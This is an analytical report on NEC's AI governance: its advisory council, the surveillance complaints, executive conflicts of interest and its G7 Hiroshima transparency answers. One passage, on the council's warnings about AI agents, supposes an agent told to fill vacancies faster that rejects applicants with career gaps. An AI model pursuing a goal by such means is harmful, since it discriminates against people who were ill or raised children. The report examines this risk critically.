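NEC calls the council external, but one of the five members was an NEC employee, and two others had ties to the company beyond the council. Yamamoto leads a research project on Human Rights by Design that NEC commissioned, according to Keio University's *Review of Check Point List on Implementation of "Human Rights-By-Design" in Society* (2025). BSR assessed NEC's effects on its employees in the year to March 2026. Such ties are common among corporate advisers, and the advice NEC has published is not flattering, but the ties mean that the council cannot replace an independent auditor.

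NEC says the council meets twice a year. In July 2023 the council discussed what NEC should do as both a user and a supplier of generative AI. A year later it told NEC that head office should take an active part in governing foreign subsidiaries and be able to respond quickly to an incident abroad.

The March 2025 meeting dealt with AI agents, and the members gave three warnings. People who rely too much on AI may end up as figureheads who take the blame for its results. An agent with a proper goal may choose a means that violates someone's rights. NEC also needs to settle in advance who is responsible if something goes wrong when several agents work together.

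The second warning is the least obvious because checking an agent's goal alone would not reveal the problem. An employer might reasonably tell an agent to fill vacancies faster. If the agent found that applicants with career gaps take longer to assess, it could save time by rejecting them, and many of them would be people who had been ill or had raised children.

In March 2026 the council considered how closely people should supervise AI. The usual safeguard is for a person to review each output. Members suggested that in some areas people could instead monitor the system's overall risk and performance, and that NEC should decide this for each area according to how much moral judgement the task needs. This is a realistic response to agents that take many small steps, but a supervisor who monitors only overall measures may miss a serious wrong to one person.

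NEC reports that in the year to March 2026 it examined how to respond to the human rights risks of AI agents, but it does not give the outcome. It put cotomi Agent on sale in August 2025.

### Training and targets

NEC gives its employees web-based training on AI and human rights once a year. It covers AI ethics, new laws, privacy and the Principles. In fiscal 2025, 97% of employees completed it, and in fiscal 2026, 95.6% did. The Japanese databook lists the 95.6% figure under 2025 because NEC's Japanese and English publications number the same year differently.

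These figures are good evidence that the course reaches nearly everyone at the parent company, but they do not measure what employees learn or whether they handle projects differently afterwards. The 2026 figure also covers only NEC Corporation's own employees, whereas subsidiaries handle many dealings with foreign customers. NEC reports that completion of a separate course on business and human rights fell at the parent company from 90.8% in fiscal 2025 to 83.5% in fiscal 2026.

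NEC's earlier targets were even less informative. Under the plan that ended in March 2026, its company-wide target for AI and human rights was "application" of the Principles, and NEC reported the result in the same words. The targets for the period to March 2031 are better because NEC intends to evaluate whether the training works and to have no serious incidents.

Whether NEC meets the second target depends on what it counts as a serious incident, which it does not define in the databook's chapter on AI. It could therefore exclude harm that a customer causes with software that works as intended. In the same chapter, NEC names this danger for the new plan, saying that customers could use its AI for surveillance that violates citizens' rights, even though NEC did not intend it.

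### The complaints of 2022

Four years earlier, critics had accused NEC of contributing to such surveillance. The first complaint concerned sales of surveillance technology in Latin America, about which the digital rights organisation Access Now asked the company seven questions. The second came from *HART Attack*, a report on Homeland Advanced Recognition Technology (HART), a biometric database of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The report said the database would "supercharge surveillance and threaten rights" and accused NEC of contributing to these violations.

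In its reply on Latin America, dated 10 June 2022, NEC (2022) set out its "basic standpoint" before turning to the seven questions. The standpoint has three main points: NEC has adopted the Principles, obeys the law of each country, and treats human rights as the highest priority. None of these points deals with a particular sale, so any real answer to the charge would have to be in the responses to the questions.

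The HART reply had no such second part. On 29 July NEC (2022) only repeated the three points in the same words. It did not confirm or deny that it supplied technology for HART, describe what the technology did, or mention a risk check. Because the reply only restates NEC's commitments, it does not answer the critics, who had in effect asked whether NEC's conduct matched them.

NEC may have said so little because government contracts often restrict what a supplier can disclose, and because a supplier cannot see how officials use a database day to day. But NEC could have explained its general procedure for government customers without revealing anything about this one.

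A newer case is a harder test of the principles because the supplier is known. In January 2026 DHS named NEC as the vendor behind Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to identify people by their faces, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that the app draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, and that agents have used it on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants.

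The American privacy group EPIC (2025) and its allies had called on the government to stop using the app in the field. They cited a DHS document under which people cannot opt out and the government keeps their data for 15 years, even if they are US citizens. Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues* summarises a later report that accuses DHS of policing itself and of conditionally approving face recognition tools despite questions about their testing.

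DHS decides whom its agents scan and how long it keeps the data. But in the English version of the Principles, NEC promises to ensure that customers use its products with respect for human rights. If the critics' account is right, NEC has not kept that promise. Under the Japanese version, NEC would only have to show that it tried, for example by setting conditions in the contract or refusing to supply some functions.

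People scanned by agents also have no obvious way to complain to NEC. NEC's account of AI and human rights gives a customer service centre for Japan as the grievance channel, and the company's compliance hotline is for employees and suppliers.

### One executive for governance and sales

None of these complaints concerned cotomi, but the same governance officer, Yoshizaki, was responsible for it and had a commercial interest in it. As CDO, he oversaw both the Generative AI Hub, which Kochu (2024) set up, and the rules that might delay the products the Hub sold.

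There is a good case for this arrangement because the Hub's digital trust specialists worked beside its developers and could raise a problem at the planning stage. A compliance department outside the business often hears about a product when it is nearly finished and changes are expensive. The CDO could also order changes to the product, whereas an outside department could only object. And because he was responsible for the checks, he could not blame another executive for them if something went wrong.

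The argument against it is that it creates a conflict of interest. NEC had a sales target for generative AI. If the Digital Trust Strategy Office had wanted three more months of tests before the release of cotomi v3, it would have had to ask the executive whose organisation was waiting to sell the model. Commercial pressure could have influenced his answer even if he acted in good faith, because a delay would certainly have lost sales, while releasing the model without the extra tests only might have caused harm.

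The Risk Control and Compliance Committee could overrule the CDO, but it relied largely on him to report problems to it. NEC's internal auditors visit each part of the group about once every three years, and Yoshizaki was CDO for three years in total.

By contrast, NEC's Chief Legal Officer is responsible for protecting personal data, and the board receives a report on it at least once a year. The same separation would have suited AI. The main advantage of the CDO's double role came from specialists and developers working side by side, which they could have continued to do while another executive, such as the CRCO, made the final decisions on risk.

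NEC's April 2026 reorganisation was an opportunity to make this change. If Yamada is now the governance officer, the conflict remains, because he is also responsible for NEC's research and business development. Appointing an officer from legal or compliance would remove most of the conflict.

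## NEC's part in Japanese and international AI safety policy

Japan governs AI mainly through voluntary guidance, and NEC has helped write some of it. No Japanese law on AI requires the checks that NEC carries out under the Principles.

The main document is the AI Guidelines for Business, which the communications and economy ministries first issued on 19 April 2024. It replaced three earlier sets of guidelines and covers companies that develop, provide or use AI. NEC does all three with cotomi. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026) lists revisions to the guidelines on 28 March 2025 (version 1.1) and 31 March 2026 (version 1.2).

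Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, according to *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025). Under the Act, companies must cooperate with government policy on AI. The government can investigate violations of people's rights and advise the companies involved, but the Act gives it no power to fine them. In August 2026 the government added principles urging AI companies, including foreign ones operating in Japan, to disclose their training data, according to *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (The Japan Times, 2026).

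The European Union chose a stricter approach with its AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and regulates them accordingly. In its comments on the proposed law, NEC agreed with the proposal's human-centred rules and respect for basic rights, and stressed the importance of discussing an international framework.

Japan founded its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2024 to help companies evaluate AI. In March 2025 AISI revised its guides on what to evaluate and on red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a system fail. The institute tried red teaming on a prototype AI system and added detailed procedures to the red-teaming guide so that companies could repeat the tests. It has also released an open-source evaluation tool.

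### Committees, standards and research

NEC has a seat on the communications ministry's Conference toward AI Network Society and on its AI Governance Review Committee, which worked on the AI Guidelines for Business. NEC's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mentions the company's membership of government committees but does not name the committees or NEC's representatives. By contrast, ABEJA, a smaller Japanese AI company, states in its own *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that its employees sat on the committee for the AI Guidelines for Business.

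NEC also works on technical standards through the international bodies ISO, IEC and ITU and the European body ETSI. It has taken part in work on IEEE P7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, and on machine learning quality guidelines from AIST, a Japanese government research institute. In its answer about standards in the Hiroshima questionnaire, NEC also cited its high ranking by number of papers at leading AI conferences, which is evidence of research strength but does not show which standards NEC applies to cotomi.

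NEC's project on detecting false information, which the government selected for funding for a third year in 2026, has more direct practical value. In the Hiroshima report, NEC also describes research on comparing an AI's answer with the original text to find invented statements. Cotomi's fact-checking function addresses the same problem.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process after their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. That December they endorsed a set of guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code has 11 items, including reducing risks before release, publishing a system's limits, and protecting personal data and intellectual property.

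In 2024 the G7 agreed on a questionnaire to show who follows its voluntary code of conduct. It had help from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Ema and colleagues list 17 organisations that helped to shape the questionnaire, of which NEC and the telecommunications company NTT were the only Japanese ones. NEC was also one of seven Japanese companies that had agreed to take part by the launch on 7 February 2025, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Launch of the “Reporting Framework” for the International Code of Conduct* (2025).

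The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, from identifying risks to using AI for the public good. Companies answered in their own words. The OECD publishes the answers in full but does not review or verify them, so a report shows which practices a company is willing to claim publicly but does not prove that the company follows them.

NEC submitted its answers on 14 April 2025. It does not name cotomi in them, and refers only to its "generative AI business" and to models with "lightweight configurations". A hospital or ministry considering cotomi could not tell which answers applied to the model.

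The questionnaire is partly to blame. Ema and colleagues interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 companies to report, including NEC, and published their comments anonymously. Some did not know whether to describe particular models or company-wide policies, and many found the purpose of some questions unclear. Several Japanese companies also had trouble coordinating answers between departments. But NEC had helped shape the questionnaire, so it was better placed than most to find out what the questions meant.

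### Red teaming and outside tests

One question was how companies test a model before it leaves development, for example by red teaming. NEC answered that its developers scan for vulnerabilities themselves or have internal security teams run penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system. These checks are compulsory or recommended, depending on the level of security.

Penetration tests mainly look for weaknesses in the computer system around a model. Red teaming a language model also has to cover the model's own behaviour, such as whether a cleverly worded request makes it reveal confidential data. NEC does not describe any such tests in its answer.

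NEC's measurements have the same gap. Before shipment, NEC rates software flaws with CVSS, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10. NEC could score a flaw that let an outsider read a hospital's stored conversations with cotomi, but the scale would not apply if cotomi gave a doctor the wrong dose of a drug, although that error might do the patient more harm.

NEC says the security specialists who carry out "independent external testing" can come from its own staff or other NEC group companies, as long as they are not part of the project. Such a team can be more honest about the developers' mistakes than the developers themselves, but it still works for a group that wants to sell the product.

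NEC also has an outside party assess the security of its generative AI. It shares the results with the model's developers and the business divisions, which discuss what to change. This is the strongest evidence of independent testing in the report. NEC does not name the outside party, though it announced in 2023 that it planned to use Robust Intelligence. It also gives no results and does not mention Japan's AI Safety Institute as a tester or partner.

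NTT answers the same question more briefly but more clearly in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), because it specifies which products get outside red teaming. It seeks third-party red teaming for language models that the general public uses. Its own teams check systems that answer questions using one organisation's documents.

NEC does not mention tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or plan a cyberattack. Neither do NTT and ABEJA, and the first questionnaire did not ask about such tests by name. The omission was minor for the cotomi of early 2025, because stronger models were already free to download and an attacker had little reason to choose cotomi. NEC would still have done better to explain this than to leave the subject out.

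### Bias and model weights

NEC says it has built a dataset for detecting bias and uses it to inspect AI when it ships. With partner companies, it has also introduced guardrails, which are filters that check a model's output while people are using it. Guardrails complement the inspection because a test before shipment cannot include every request users will make.

NEC does not explain what the dataset contains or how much bias would stop a shipment. NTT describes its method more clearly. It changes details such as gender, age or race and checks that the output does not become biased. A tester could give a model two job applications that differ only in the applicant's gender and compare its assessments. Anyone with access to the model could repeat this test. NTT does not publish its results either.

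The questionnaire also asked how companies protect unreleased model weights (a model's parameters). Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's permission and remove its safeguards.

NEC answered by describing its general rules for important information. Each business owner decides which information is important and manages it strictly under the Three Lines Model, in which business units manage their own risks, a second group oversees them and internal auditors check both. NEC also monitors for leaks and suspicious behaviour by employees. It scans internet-facing servers four times a year and reviews its security measures at a twice-yearly meeting.

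These are sensible precautions, and they probably cover cotomi's weights on NEC's own machines. For on-premises customers, protection of the weights depends on the contract, the customer's security and any encryption NEC has added. The answer does not address these customers or mention any of these safeguards.

### Training data and incidents

The clearest differences between the three companies concern what they tell the public.

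| Subject | NEC (April 2025) | NTT (April 2025) | ABEJA (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | Gives information to customers and others on request | Does not publish them | Publishes them on its blog and elsewhere |
| Incidents | Informs each customer; does not inform the public | Shares information with government, industry and universities; plans to share cases within its group | Will publish them where it publishes its model |
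| Rewards for reporting flaws | None | None | None |

NEC pays no rewards to outsiders who report flaws, which is not unusual. Companies that offer rewards hope that people who find flaws will report them instead of selling or publicising them. NTT accepts that rewards could work for large consumer services but has not introduced them.

NEC is slightly more open than NTT about training data because it offers information on request. However, it promises only to respond "appropriately", which leaves it free to decide how much to give. An author could ask whether cotomi had learned from her novels, but NEC does not say that she would get a list of sources. The government's 2026 principles put more pressure on companies to publish this information without waiting for a request.

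ABEJA is open partly because of its business model. It has published a language model for anyone to download, so it has less to protect, and the download page is an obvious place for warnings. NEC sells a closed model and would have to create a page for them.

ABEJA also says that it does not develop AI that poses human rights problems or accept contracts for it. NEC makes no such commitment in its Hiroshima report. Such a commitment would have been relevant to the complaints about NEC's surveillance technology.

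Asked in the questionnaire what it publishes about its systems' capabilities, limits and test results, NEC listed its Principles, its sustainability reports, the page on its Digital Trust Advisory Council and a technical article on AI governance. None of these is a safety report on a particular model. NEC keeps its detailed rules confidential but gives one example of a change to them. It revised its policy on image generation because it saw a higher risk of copyright infringement than with text.

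Some of NEC's answers do not fit the questions. NEC gave the same list of six research topics in answer to three questions, about research on AI safety, reducing social and environmental risks, and increasing AI's benefits. The list includes a dataset for assessing bias and a tool for checking facts, which are relevant to safety but hardly to environmental benefits. NEC's small models, which use less electricity, would have been a better example, but NEC mentioned them only in answer to another question.

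Brevity alone does not explain the weaknesses in NEC's report. NTT's report is 12 pages long and ABEJA's is 10, according to the appendix of *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), yet both companies answered some questions more precisely than NEC did.

### Telling customers instead of the public

NEC would probably argue in its defence that it sells to businesses, not consumers. NEC says it is customary to report and explain problems to each customer and to make improvements. A bank that uses cotomi needs details about its own system, but those details would mean little to most other people and might help an attacker. The bank may also not want its competitors to learn about the problems from NEC.

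Ema and colleagues found that this difficulty is common. Companies that sell to businesses may have documents ready for clients but are often less used to explaining themselves to consumers. The researchers proposed that each company state its intended readers at the start of its report. They also warned that simple rankings of the reports could discourage companies from taking part.

The defence is convincing for technical details and for incidents that concern a single customer, but weaker when the same model serves many customers. Suppose one bank discovers that cotomi regularly misreads a common type of contract. Other banks that use the same version, or are about to buy it, need to know. NEC may well warn them, but it says that it informs each customer about that customer's own system, and it does not disclose what it tells customers or how often.

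The people a system affects are not NEC's customers. When asked how users know they are dealing with AI, NEC answered that it prepares a licence agreement for each model and system. If a city used cotomi to answer residents' questions, the city would see that agreement, but the residents probably would not. ABEJA labels its chatbots as AI on the opening screen or in a similar place, which informs the people reading the answers.

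NEC could publish more without exposing any customer. It could give the number of serious incidents each year, name the tests cotomi has to pass and report what share of the model's answers it found to be biased before release.

### The second report

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, and OECD (2026) lists NEC among more than 50 organisations that had promised to complete it. NEC did so, and the OECD lists the company's second report under the third quarter of 2026, with a publication date of 2 October. SoftBank and Preferred Networks had also promised to complete the questionnaire but were not on the list for the new version by 30 November.

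The new version combines boxes to tick with written answers, which makes vague replies harder to give. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has several questions that bear directly on the gaps in NEC's first report:

- Internal red teaming and independent third-party red teaming have separate boxes, and companies must say whether a national AI safety institute is involved.
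- Companies can state whether they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, that trigger extra safeguards.
- They must describe who has the authority to release a model and what evidence that person needs.
- They must say what incentives they offer for reporting flaws, with paid rewards as one option.

The question about authority is especially relevant to NEC because the company has not named the person who can stop a project under its risk checks. The OECD still does not verify the answers.

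OECD staff have begun to analyse the new reports, and their paper *Inside AI risk management* covers 31 submitted between June and September 2026. The OECD's list has exactly 31 reports dated 2 October, so the paper presumably covers NEC's.

A second analysis, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, covers AI agents, the type of product NEC now sells as cotomi Agent. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or use AI agents, and 20 of those 26 have specific ways to identify the risks. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach.

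An agent that works in a browser can do little damage if it can only read a company's holiday calendar, but the same model can do much more if it can also approve payments. An employer would need to know whether NEC assesses cotomi Agent separately for each set of permissions or only once for the model.
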